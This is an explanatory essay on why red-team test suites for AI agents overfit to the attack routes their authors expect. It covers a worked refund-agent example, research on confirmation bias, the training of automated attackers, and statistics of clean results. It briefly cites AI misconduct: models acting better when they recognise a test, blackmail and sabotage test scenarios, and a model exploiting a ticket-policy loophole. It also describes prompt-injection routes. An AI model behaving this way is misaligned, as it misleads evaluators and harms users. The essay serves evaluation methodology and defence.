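# Overfitting of red-team test cases to the routes their authors expected

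## Background: how an author's expectation enters a test case

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before somebody else does. The attackers may be people, language models or both. Developers usually keep the attacks that worked in a stored set of test cases, called a suite, and run them again on later versions. Whoever writes a case tends to have a particular way of causing the harm in mind. A suite can reflect that expectation so closely that a system passes every case and still fails when an attacker tries something the authors did not think of. The word overfitting comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that has adapted to its test questions instead of to the task, and it fits some parts of this problem better than others.

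The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. It lists the team's make-up and instructions among the factors that affect how much the team covers.

### The parts of a case

Every test case starts from a hazard, the harmful outcome it tests for, for example a payment to the wrong person. The case author, a person or a language model, then writes an input or builds a setting, such as a message, a conversation or a fake customer database. The system under test is the model or agent that receives the input, together with its safeguards. The grader is the rule, program, person or model that determines whether the run passed.

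A route is one way of reaching the hazard. People in computer security have distinguished routes from hazards for decades. Schneier's *Attack Trees* puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the different ways of achieving it at the leaves. For a physical safe, the root is "open the safe".

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains cases of this sort for a retail assistant with 33 tools and a written company policy. In one scenario, the hazard is that the assistant issues a refund as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. A language model plays the customer, follows a story and a list of persuasion tactics, and adapts to the assistant's replies. The grader counts a run as safe only if the assistant called no forbidden tool and left the database in what the authors had marked as the safe end state, with some leeway for wording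 in free-text fields.

### The refund agent

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent must never refund the wrong person, but ten routes can lead to that error. The test-case author knows four of the routes well and writes 25 cases for each. The developers use the failures to repair the agent until it blocks all four.

| Route to a wrong refund | Cases in the suite | Agent after the repair |
|---|---|---|
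| An impostor poses as the customer | 25 | Blocks it |
| A caller claims to act for a relative | 25 | Blocks it |
| A caller cites an approval that staff never gave | 25 | Blocks it |
| A caller presses the agent to skip the identity check | 25 | Blocks it |
| A caller shares the customer's name | 0 | Fails |
| A caller changes the account's contact details first | 0 | Fails |
| One buyer in a joint order claims the other's money | 0 | Fails |
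| A forwarded document contains instructions to the agent | 0 | Fails |
| A request arrives in a language the safeguards handle badly | 0 | Fails |
| An old record still lists a former account holder | 0 | Fails |

Write *n* for the number of cases on a route, *w* for the share of real attacks that use it, and *b* for whether the agent blocks it (1 if it does, 0 if not). Then, summing over the ten routes:

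pass rate on the suite = Σ*nb* / Σ*n* = 100/100 = 100%

share of attacks stopped = Σ*wb* = 4 × 0.1 = 40%, if attackers use all ten routes equally

The attack success rate, the share of adversarial cases in which the harmful outcome occurs, is therefore 0% on the suite and 60% in use.

Each block of 25 is a case family, a group of cases that share one route and differ only in wording or detail. Counting cases, or topic labels such as "refund fraud", gives the suite's apparent coverage, and 100 cases on a single hazard look thorough. Route coverage is the share of routes that the suite exercises, here four in ten. Routes can also be weighted by how often attackers use them. If the four familiar routes made up 85% of attempts, weighted route coverage would be 85%, and the author's choice would look sensible as long as the weights stayed the same. They may not, because attackers who find four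 routes closed have good reason to try the rest.

Adding 900 cases from the same four families would change only the reported score, to 1,000 out of 1,000. A better agent that compares the payee with the order record before every refund might block all ten routes, but it would also score 100 out of 100, so the suite cannot distinguish the two agents. Narrow route coverage does no harm if the safeguard is general, but the score doesn't show whether it is.

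Developers also enlarge real suites by varying a few handwritten tasks. TACT-Bench contains 2,024 adversarial tasks, all derived from 17 that Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote by hand. Software made eight copies of each with new names, orders and account details, and the originals and copies each come in four styles of delivery, for a total of 612 tasks. The other 1,412 put an unrelated, legitimate request before one of these attacks. Adding that request was useful because it raised the average failure rate of six models by 17 percentage points, and the simulated customer's improvisation adds some variety within a task. Still, the number of separate ideas about wrongdoing in the suite is closer to 17 than to 2,024. Hashemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and check that their main result holds when each of the 17 scenarios counts equally.

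A plan for the suite helps only if it specifies routes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, recommends a written specification with attack categories, a minimum number of cases per category, difficulty targets and a scoring rubric; without one, nobody can know what fraction of the possible attacks a team has covered. But the refund suite could meet the specification's coverage requirement if the only relevant category were "refund fraud, at least 100 cases".

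### The input

An author who expects an impostor writes a stranger who gives some wrong answers and grows impatient. The same expectation shapes the setting. If no two customers in the fake database share a name, no run can end in a mix-up between customers with the same name, however the conversation goes.

Customer-service tests differ in what the attacker knows. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) gave its automated attacker knowledge of the company's rules, and the attacker's tailored persuasion worked better than conventional jailbreaks, the stock methods for getting a model to drop its restrictions. Hashemi Rad and colleagues hide the rules from their attacker. A dishonest customer could plausibly know the rules or not, and a test suite built on either assumption will have few cases for the routes that the other makes likely.

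Some of these expectations are so ordinary that the author does not notice them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that a benchmark's list of harms and contexts reflects whoever built it, and that searching harder within the list does not add the missing entries. In the essay's best precedent, academic cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures.

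Gaikwad also ran a small test of language as part of the setting. A Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 when the same requests were machine-translated into five other languages, making 375 prompts. Another model labelled the answers, and both the translation and the labelling could contain errors, so the exact rate deserves little trust, though the difference from English is harder to dismiss.

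### The grader

Suppose the author expects the agent to skip the identity check, and so has the grader look for refunds issued without that check. An agent that performs the check and then pays the wrong person passes. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a 100-scenario test of a voice agent for a fictional bank, guards against part of this by scoring both whether the agent verified the caller before acting and whether private information stayed private.

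Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the true criterion for a harmful result from the judge that stands in for it. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real harms that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Imagine a broader refund suite, with ten cases on each of the ten routes. The repaired agent now sends 60 wrong refunds in 100 runs, so α is 0.6. A grader that recognises harm only on the four familiar routes catches none of the 60, and if it raises no false alarms it reports an attack success rate of zero. The inputs cover every route and the result is still 100 out of 100.

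A grader can also mark a response as a failure because it took a route the test's author did not expect. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic on an airline test in which Claude got round a ban on changing cheap tickets by upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The expected answer was a refusal, and Anthropic says the grader recorded a failure "because Claude's way of helping the customer was unanticipated". Whether that verdict was unfair is debatable, since Anthropic also described the behaviour as exploiting a loophole.

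Both errors appear in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a study of AI-written code. On one benchmark, the code for 23 tasks began to pass its security tests once the model received explicit security requirements. For 17 of these tasks, the code failed at least one test of ordinary function, in seven cases because it enforced a requirement the test was not written to handle. In two tasks, a judge read the code and passed it on every security test, although the code did not run.

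### The fix

When a test case fails, developers use it to work out what to repair. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to make sure an old fault has not come back. This is good engineering, but it also means that a growing share of the suite consists of tests for faults that developers have already fixed.

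How widely a repair works depends on what the system learned from it. Some guard models, which screen inputs for attacks, had learned the vocabulary of the known attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that these models refused far less often once the experimenters removed words typical of attacks, although the intent of the text had not changed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrow repair at Anthropic. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%, and using better-reasoned answers cut it to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misconduct on held-out measures, which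 covered other situations. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, matched the best result on the tests and did better on a broader assessment. A repair can therefore generalise, but we cannot tell whether it has from scores on the original cases.

### Which of these is overfitting

In the strict sense, only the fix is. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of image-recognition models, defines overfitting to a test set as the gap between accuracy on that set and accuracy on the underlying distribution of data. The gap opens when researchers adapt their designs to the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between the error on an old test set *S* and on a new one *S′* accordingly:

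*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

Here *L* is the error rate, and *D* and *D′* are the populations the two sets come from. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning a system to its test. The second is the effect of the difference between the populations, and the third is the effect of chance in sampling.

An adaptivity gap needs a system that depends on the test set, and an author who merely writes a narrow input or a narrow grader has not touched the system. Before its repair, suppose the refund agent blocked nothing. It failed all 100 cases and would have failed against every real attack, so the narrow suite gave the right answer. After the repair the suite shows no errors while 60% of attacks succeed, and it was the repair that opened the gap. (This takes *D* to be all wrong refunds, which is what the developers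 care about. If *D* is only the kind of case this author would write, a fresh batch from the same author would pass too, and the 60 points move to the middle bracket.)

Narrow inputs and graders inflate apparent coverage even when nobody has repaired anything. A second shop might buy an agent whose makers never saw the suite, but which blocks the four best-known routes because most developers train against those. It would score 100 out of 100 and stop 40% of attacks, the same as the first shop's agent. Its score would be just as misleading, even though nothing was overfitted.

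A drop in performance on new red-team cases does not by itself prove overfitting to the old ones. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and models with higher original scores tended to lose less. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that adaptation to the old ones was an unlikely explanation. With red-team cases, there is more reason to suspect overfitting where developers have trained on close copies of the cases.

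### Neighbouring problems

Leaked test answers are a different fault. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for test examples that enter the training data, and found that one base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test along with their reference solutions. In December 2025, the maintainers of the leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline*, a customer-service test, withdrew one agent's results because its demonstration file contained test examples. The refund agent has memorised nothing and does block four routes, however the request is worded.

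A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding of internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) points out that such recognition can mean behaviour in a test no longer predicts behaviour in use. A model that recognises tests could fail in use on the same routes it passed in testing, and adding routes to the suite would not expose the problem.

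Having too few cases is the easiest of these problems to confuse with narrow routes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats them as separate conditions: a test needs enough cases, its inputs must represent real use, and success must carry over to situations outside the test. For a harm that occurs in 1% of attempts, Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5%. The refund cases are far from independent, and their effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information, is well under 100. Still, the test fails because its routes are narrow, not because it has too few cases. Ten thousand cases on the same four routes would never expose the agent, while five attacks drawn at random from real use would expose it with a probability of 99%, since the chance that all five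 fall on blocked routes is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

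## Experiments on authors: why people and language models repeat familiar routes

The refund suite's author kept writing cases for the same four routes. By 1960, psychologists were giving students number puzzles to study this kind of habit. Later experiments used software testers, and recent ones use language models that write attacks.

### The 2-4-6 puzzle

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fitted a simple rule. The students looked for the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to use as few sets as they could, but to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident.

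The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit the suspected rule and the real one, so the student could keep getting yeses without noticing the mistake. Trying 2, 4, 7, which fits only the real rule, would have exposed it at once.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried 8.0 sets on average, against 3.7 for the 22 who first announced a wrong rule. They were also much more willing to try sets that clashed with their own ideas. Wason calculated each student's ratio of clashing to agreeing sets, which averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first set reappeared as at least part of the rule they announced.

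After being told they were wrong, ten of the 22 got the rule right on their second announcement. But three students kept announcing the same rule in different words, apparently believing they had changed it. A family of test cases can grow in the same way when an author rewords an attack and counts it as a new one.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Wason had picked a rule that made the students' habit fail. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called the habit positive testing, which means checking cases you expect to have the property of interest. They showed that positive testing is often the quickest way to find out you are wrong.

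To see why, imagine 1,000 possible attacks on an agent, of which 50 would succeed. An author also expects 50 to succeed, and is right about 30 of them. The author has made 20 mistakes of each sort:

expected to succeed, but fail: *z*⁺ = 20/50 = 40%

expected to fail, but succeed: *z*⁻ = 20/950 = 2.1%

The numbers of mistakes are equal, but one batch is spread over 50 attacks and the other over 950. In general, if a share *p* of all attacks succeeds and the author's guess is about the right size, then

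*z*⁺ = *z*⁻ × (1 − *p*)/*p*

So when successful attacks are in the minority, an author who tests the attacks they expect to succeed will find a mistake more often than one who tests the rest, here 19 times as often. Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rare in this sense.

Positive testing works badly when the test author's guess is correct but too narrow. Before the refund agent was repaired, every attack on the four familiar routes succeeded, as the author expected, and those results gave no sign of the other six. Positive testing is also a poor choice when one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. An attack that unexpectedly fails wastes one test, while one that unexpectedly succeeds costs a customer money. Klayman and Ha give the example of a dangerous infectious disease, where it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative.

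Searching the other 950 attacks at random would take about 48 tries for each success. Klayman and Ha's analysis suggests that it would take fewer tries to start from known successes and check whether the hypothesis predicted them. If our author could look through the 50 attacks that work, 20 of them would be ones the hypothesis had not predicted. A shop could use past fraud records as its known successes, provided its investigators had not looked only for the four familiar routes.

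The wording of the task also affects how well people do. In a 1980 experiment described by Klayman and Ha, Tweney and colleagues used Wason's rule but labelled each set "DAX" if it fitted and "MED" if it did not, instead of answering yes or no. People still tested what they expected, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to work out and did much better. A red team could similarly ask each author for a list of attacks that ought to fail, and run those too.

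### Sample designs and specifications

A new case author may get a few sample cases to show the format, but the samples also convey ideas. In Jansson and Smith's experiments on design fixation (1991), participants worked on problems such as designing a bicycle rack for a car or a spill-proof coffee cup. Half first saw a picture of an existing design, and the rest saw only the problem. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that, on all four problems, people who had seen the example used its features unusually often, even flawed ones. Most participants were final-year engineering students, but *Idea fixation in design* notes that one experiment used professional engineers, who also copied. When Purcell and Gero repeated the work, mechanical engineers fixated on the example but industrial designers did not, so the effect may depend on training.

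For software testers, the specification can act as the example. If it says that a phone-number field accepts digits, the obvious test is to type digits, and fewer people will try a number that starts with a plus sign. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people mostly tested only what the specification described. Expertise and fuller specifications reduced this tendency but did not remove it. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found the bias in every condition studied. When testers thought aloud, the ideas they chose to check came largely from the specification. A review of this research, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), put the ratio at about four tests meant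 to show that the program works for every test that challenges it.

Salman, Turhan and colleagues repeated a newer experiment three times and found the same bias (*Confirmation bias and time pressure*, 2023). In the original, 42 master's students in Oulu, Finland, designed tests for a music application. The researchers counted 18 possible tests of behaviour that the specification described and 50 of behaviour that it left open. Every student covered a larger share of the 18 than of the 50. Halving the time from 60 minutes to 30 had no detectable effect on the bias in Oulu, but it increased the bias when the researchers combined all four experiments. *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, which draws on interviews with twelve testers, also lists time pressure as a cause of the bias and experience as something that counteracts it.

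### From the laboratory to red teams

Unlike these testers, red-teamers are trying to break the system, so there is no reason to expect them to write four tests that confirm it works for every one that tries to break it. They could still make the narrower mistake Wason found, by checking whether their favourite attacks work but never whether other attacks work too. Professional red-teamers also know a lot about past attacks, can study the system's replies, and may have colleagues who think differently.

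The laboratory results therefore give us reason to expect repetition from an author who works alone, in a hurry and from examples. They do not show what share of routes a professional team misses. Wason could see what each student had overlooked because he knew the rule, but nobody has a complete list of the routes into a real system.

Early crowdsourced red teaming produced repetition because of how workers were paid. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected attacks from workers on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned more if they finished more tasks per hour. Some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for an insult, changing only the target group and initial letter. With 50 groups and 20 letters, one such template would yield 1,000 cases that all follow the same route.

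Ganguli and colleagues also labelled about 3% of the attacks by topic. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying, while self-harm and terrorism were among the rarer ones. Non-violent misconduct had the highest success rate of the five, and the researchers suggest these attacks may have been subtler.

Asking people for difficult test cases may not be enough to get them. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowdworkers for difficult multiple-choice questions about short passages and received 1,225. They then measured signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying from the passage or reusing the same phrasing across questions. The workers with the strongest signs wrote questions that models could more easily answer from only part of the material, although the instructions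 had specifically asked for questions that couldn't be answered that way. These were reading tests, and red-teamers, unlike these workers, find out whether an attack succeeded. But that feedback can also encourage repetition, since it is tempting to retry an attack that worked.

An obvious remedy is to assign each author a topic or a persona, such as an angry customer or a confused relative. It is hard to judge from topic counts how much this helps, because an author can reuse the same template on a new topic. A fair test would assign topics or personas at random and then count the routes that people used.

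### Language models that find one good attack

*A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, favoured tests that followed the specification, as human testers do.

Learning by trial and error can also lead attack models to repeat themselves. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes the usual training method. The model writes an attack *y*, the system under test replies, and a classifier scores how harmful the reply is, which gives a reward *R*(*y*) between 0 and 1. Training then increases the average reward, and the model can maximize that average by producing the single best attack every time.

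Suppose there are only three attacks, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A model that always uses the best one averages 0.9. A model that uses each in proportion to its reward (45%, 40% and 15% of the time) averages 0.77. The second model looks like a worse attacker by average reward, but it uses all three attacks. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains its attacker towards the proportional mix to get this variety.

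The proportional mix does not guarantee variety, since a model has to find an attack before it can produce it in proportion. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that an earlier attacker trained this way varied its wording but still converged on a single category of hazard. The paper's alternative works from easy attacks towards harder ones and reached six of 11 categories, though this counts the topics the attacks covered rather than the routes they took.

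Several generators can do better than one if their training differs. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), attackers trained against the target tended to converge on a single pattern, sometimes after training on just one example. Separate attackers trained on different examples converged on different patterns, though some of these rarely worked. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also uses several attackers, which specialise in different combinations of risk and style.

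Asking another company's model to write the cases may change less, because models can share blind spots. Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Four language models wrote practice conversations for probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a model by reading its internal activity. The number of conversations a probe needed depended mainly on what it monitored and where. Which model wrote the conversations, how detailed its instructions were and which model was being monitored together explained less than 10% of the variation.

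Checkervarty removed from the training set the kind of conversation on which the probe would be tested. For a probe that detects high-stakes situations, training on the remaining kinds still produced 95% of the improvement. For one that checks whether a reply followed the user's instructions, it produced about two thirds. If attacks behave similarly, a missing route is a serious loss only when repairs for similar routes do not also cover it.

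### Giving the model a list

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the spread of attacks alongside their success rate. A search can have a higher success rate than another and still find far fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites results from a red-teaming system called ASPIRE, where a search that only refined promising attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored new attacks had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

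A model can produce more varied test cases if it plans before writing them. *SIRAJ* (2025) found that 30 cases from an ordinary generator contained only 6.68 distinct harmful outcomes on average. Asking the model to list possible outcomes first produced considerably more, and the number kept growing as the list lengthened to 15. This broadens the range of hazards in a suite, but the model can still reach each of them by the same route.

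Damianakis and Psounis work from a list of routes instead. Their system tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, like the forwarded document in the refund example. A language model writes an attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques in a published taxonomy of 34 techniques, then revises the failed attacks using feedback from a second model. On a standard benchmark, against Qwen3.6-35B, the system found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques, and none of the rival systems exceeded 65%. One of those rivals, PIMiner, takes about 80% of its learning examples from just two of its seven strategies.

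When Damianakis and Psounis started their system from a proven attack, it broke the target in fewer attempts but used fewer techniques, much as a sample design led Jansson and Smith's engineers to a familiar answer. The comparison favours their system somewhat, because the same taxonomy guides its search and measures its coverage. The taxonomy also has the limit that Gaikwad described for benchmarks, since failing to test a route that its authors overlooked does not lower the coverage score.

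## What a clean result can show: the mathematics of repeated routes

A clean result is a run in which no harmful outcome occurs. It gives some information even when the test suite misses some routes, and we can work out how much with basic probability theory.

### No failures in 520 cases

Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark. Suppose also, for the moment, that the requests are independent draws from one large population. If the model's harm rate in that population is *p*, it passes all 520 with probability (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

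*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

Kaur therefore puts the upper bound on the harm rate at 0.57%, or about one attempt in 174, with 95% confidence. With any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one failure. (Dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same bound.)

Whether a clean result is reassuring depends on the harm. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass all 520 cases only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time.

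Kaur uses such numbers to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 cases divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14. Even a result with one failure would favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at a 1% rate. The benchmark is much less informative about rarer harms. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result divides the odds on the higher rate by only about 1.3.

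The same reasoning explains what was wrong with the refund suite. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an unsafe agent fails a case, and *q*₀ the chance that a safe agent fails it. After *n* independent passes, the odds that the agent is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

In the refund example, the unsafe agent is the repaired one, and the safe agent checks the payee against the order record. Both pass every case on the four familiar routes, so *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both zero and the factor is 1, however many cases there are.

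### Cases from the same family

AdvBench's requests are not really independent, since some are near-duplicates of others. Two cases from one family tend to pass or fail together, so the second adds less information than the first did. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a quantity called the design effect. If each family has *m* cases and the correlation between results within a family is *r*, then

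design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

effective sample size = number of cases / design effect

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When *m* results are independent, the variance of their average is 1/*m* of the variance of a single result. When each pair of results has correlation *r*, each result also varies with the other *m* − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

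Kaur calculates the effect of a 0.1 correlation within families of 25 cases. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 cases carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Even this small correlation reduces the suite's effective size by about 70%. With a correlation of 1, all the cases in a family would pass or fail together, and the 520 cases would carry only as much information as about 21 independent ones, the number of families.

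Making the families larger soon stops helping. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by *r* and never exceeds it. Assume a correlation of 0.1 for the refund suite, which has four families:

| Refund suite | Cases | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Four families of 25 | 100 | 29 |
| Four families of 250 | 1,000 | 39 |
| Four families of unlimited size | No limit | 40 |
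| Five families of 25 | 125 | 37 |

Twenty-five cases on a new route add nearly as much as 900 more cases on the old ones, and they might also expose a failure that the 900 could not. TACT-Bench, with its 2,024 tasks from 17 handwritten scenarios, would have an effective sample size of about 158 under the same assumption, and no amount of further copying could take it past 170. (The 0.1 is only for illustration. The true correlation could be higher or lower in either suite.)

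Kaur warns that effective sample size is a heuristic. The design effect corrects a variance, but the exact formula for the 0.57% bound requires a number of independent trials, and 153 is not literally that. The proper approach is to model the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. Another option is generalized estimating equations, which estimate the average failure rate while allowing for correlation within families. Putting 153 into the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1.9%, while a beta-binomial calculation with 21 families of 25 gives about 1.2%. Both are at least twice the original 0.57%.

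A clean result also makes *r* impossible to estimate. If nothing fails, the results do not vary, so the developers cannot see whether failures cluster in families. They would have to estimate *r* from an earlier version of the system that failed some cases, or assume a cautious upper limit.

Evaluators must first decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if each attack is based on the reply to the last. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different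 operator or random seed. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about correlation.

### Routes that have no cases

Correcting for families makes the bound more accurate for the routes in the suite but doesn't account for routes outside it. Let *Q* be the mix of attacks in the suite and *P* the mix in real use. A clean result bounds the harm rate under *Q*, but Kaur shows with a simple construction that it does not bound the rate under *P*. Suppose the system fails only in some region *A*, which test cases almost never reach and real attacks almost always do. Then the suite will probably come back clean, even though nearly every real attack will succeed.

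In the refund example, *A* consists of the six routes without test cases. A million independent passes on the other four would lower the upper bound on the harm rate under *Q* to 0.0003%, but the harm rate under *P* would still be 60%.

An evaluator who wants to say something about *P* therefore needs an assumption that links it to *Q*. The assumption could be about attackers. If the suite's routes account for a share *c* of real attacks, and the suite contains those routes in realistic proportions, then in the worst case

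harm rate in use ≤ *c* × (upper bound from the suite) + (1 − *c*)

In the more favourable version of the refund example, the four familiar routes make up 85% of attempts. With 520 independent passes, the harm rate in use could still be as high as 0.85 × 0.57% + 15%, or about 15.5%. Ten times as many passes would lower that only to about 15.05%, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missing routes.

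The assumption could also be about the safeguard. If the developers can show that the agent compares every payee with the order record, a pass on one route becomes evidence about others. To show this, they would have to inspect the agent or test it on routes that were not used in the repair.

Chouldechova and colleagues want red teams to define the population they are measuring before they quote an attack success rate. They treat the rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial, which means little unless we know which patients it describes. Their proposed threat model specifies what counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Every attacker of the refund agent wants the same thing, so the distribution of goals would not distinguish one route from another, and the routes would have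 to be specified in the conditions.

To gauge how much *P* and *Q* differ in practice, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The first comparison used word frequencies, and the second used a neural network's numerical representation of each text. Requests from the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries.

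But these queries come from ordinary use, and most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, so we should expect an adversarial benchmark to look different from their messages. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

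Text similarity is also a poor measure of whether two attacks share a route. An impostor and a customer with the same name as the account holder could send the refund agent exactly the same message.

### What a second author adds

If one author has overlooked six routes, the shop could ask another author to write cases too. Let *t* be the chance that an author misses a given route. Some routes are easy to think of and have a low *t*, while others have a high one. For any single route, two authors who work separately both miss it with probability *t*². The average over all routes is

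chance that both miss = mean(*t*²) = mean(*t*)² + variance(*t*)

The last step uses the definition of variance. If the two authors' omissions are independent, the answer is mean(*t*)². Otherwise, the variance is the error in that answer, and it can never be negative.

Suppose an author's probability of missing a route, *t*, is 0.1 for half of all routes and 0.7 for the other half. An author then misses 40% of routes on average. If two authors' misses were independent, the share of routes that both miss would be 0.4² = 16%. The actual share is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 25%, and the 9-point difference is the variance of *t*.

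A route has a 50% chance of being hard, but if the first author missed it, that chance rises to 0.7/(0.1 + 0.7) = 87.5%. The probability that the second author will miss it then rises from 40% to 62.5%. The authors tend to miss the same routes, even though they never spoke to each other, because they found the same routes difficult.

| Number of authors | Routes that all miss, if omissions were independent | Routes that all miss in this example |
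|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% |

More authors always help in this example, but much less than they would under independence. If some routes also had *t* = 1, meaning that no author would ever think of them, more authors of the same kind would never uncover them.

The result comes from software engineering. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered what happens when some inputs are harder to handle than others. They defined the "intensity" of an input, which corresponds to *t*, as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail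 on it. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if the intensity is the same for practically every input.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs can have very low failure rates and still be far from independent. In one of their examples, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs, but up to 10% of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. A vote among five programs then reduces failures by a factor of about 100. If their failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000.

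Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a more extreme example. Their hypothetical programs all handle 99% of inputs correctly and often fail on the rest. One program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail on 0.37%, but if their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.0034%. A test suite could behave similarly if most routes are obvious to everyone and a few are obscure to almost everyone.

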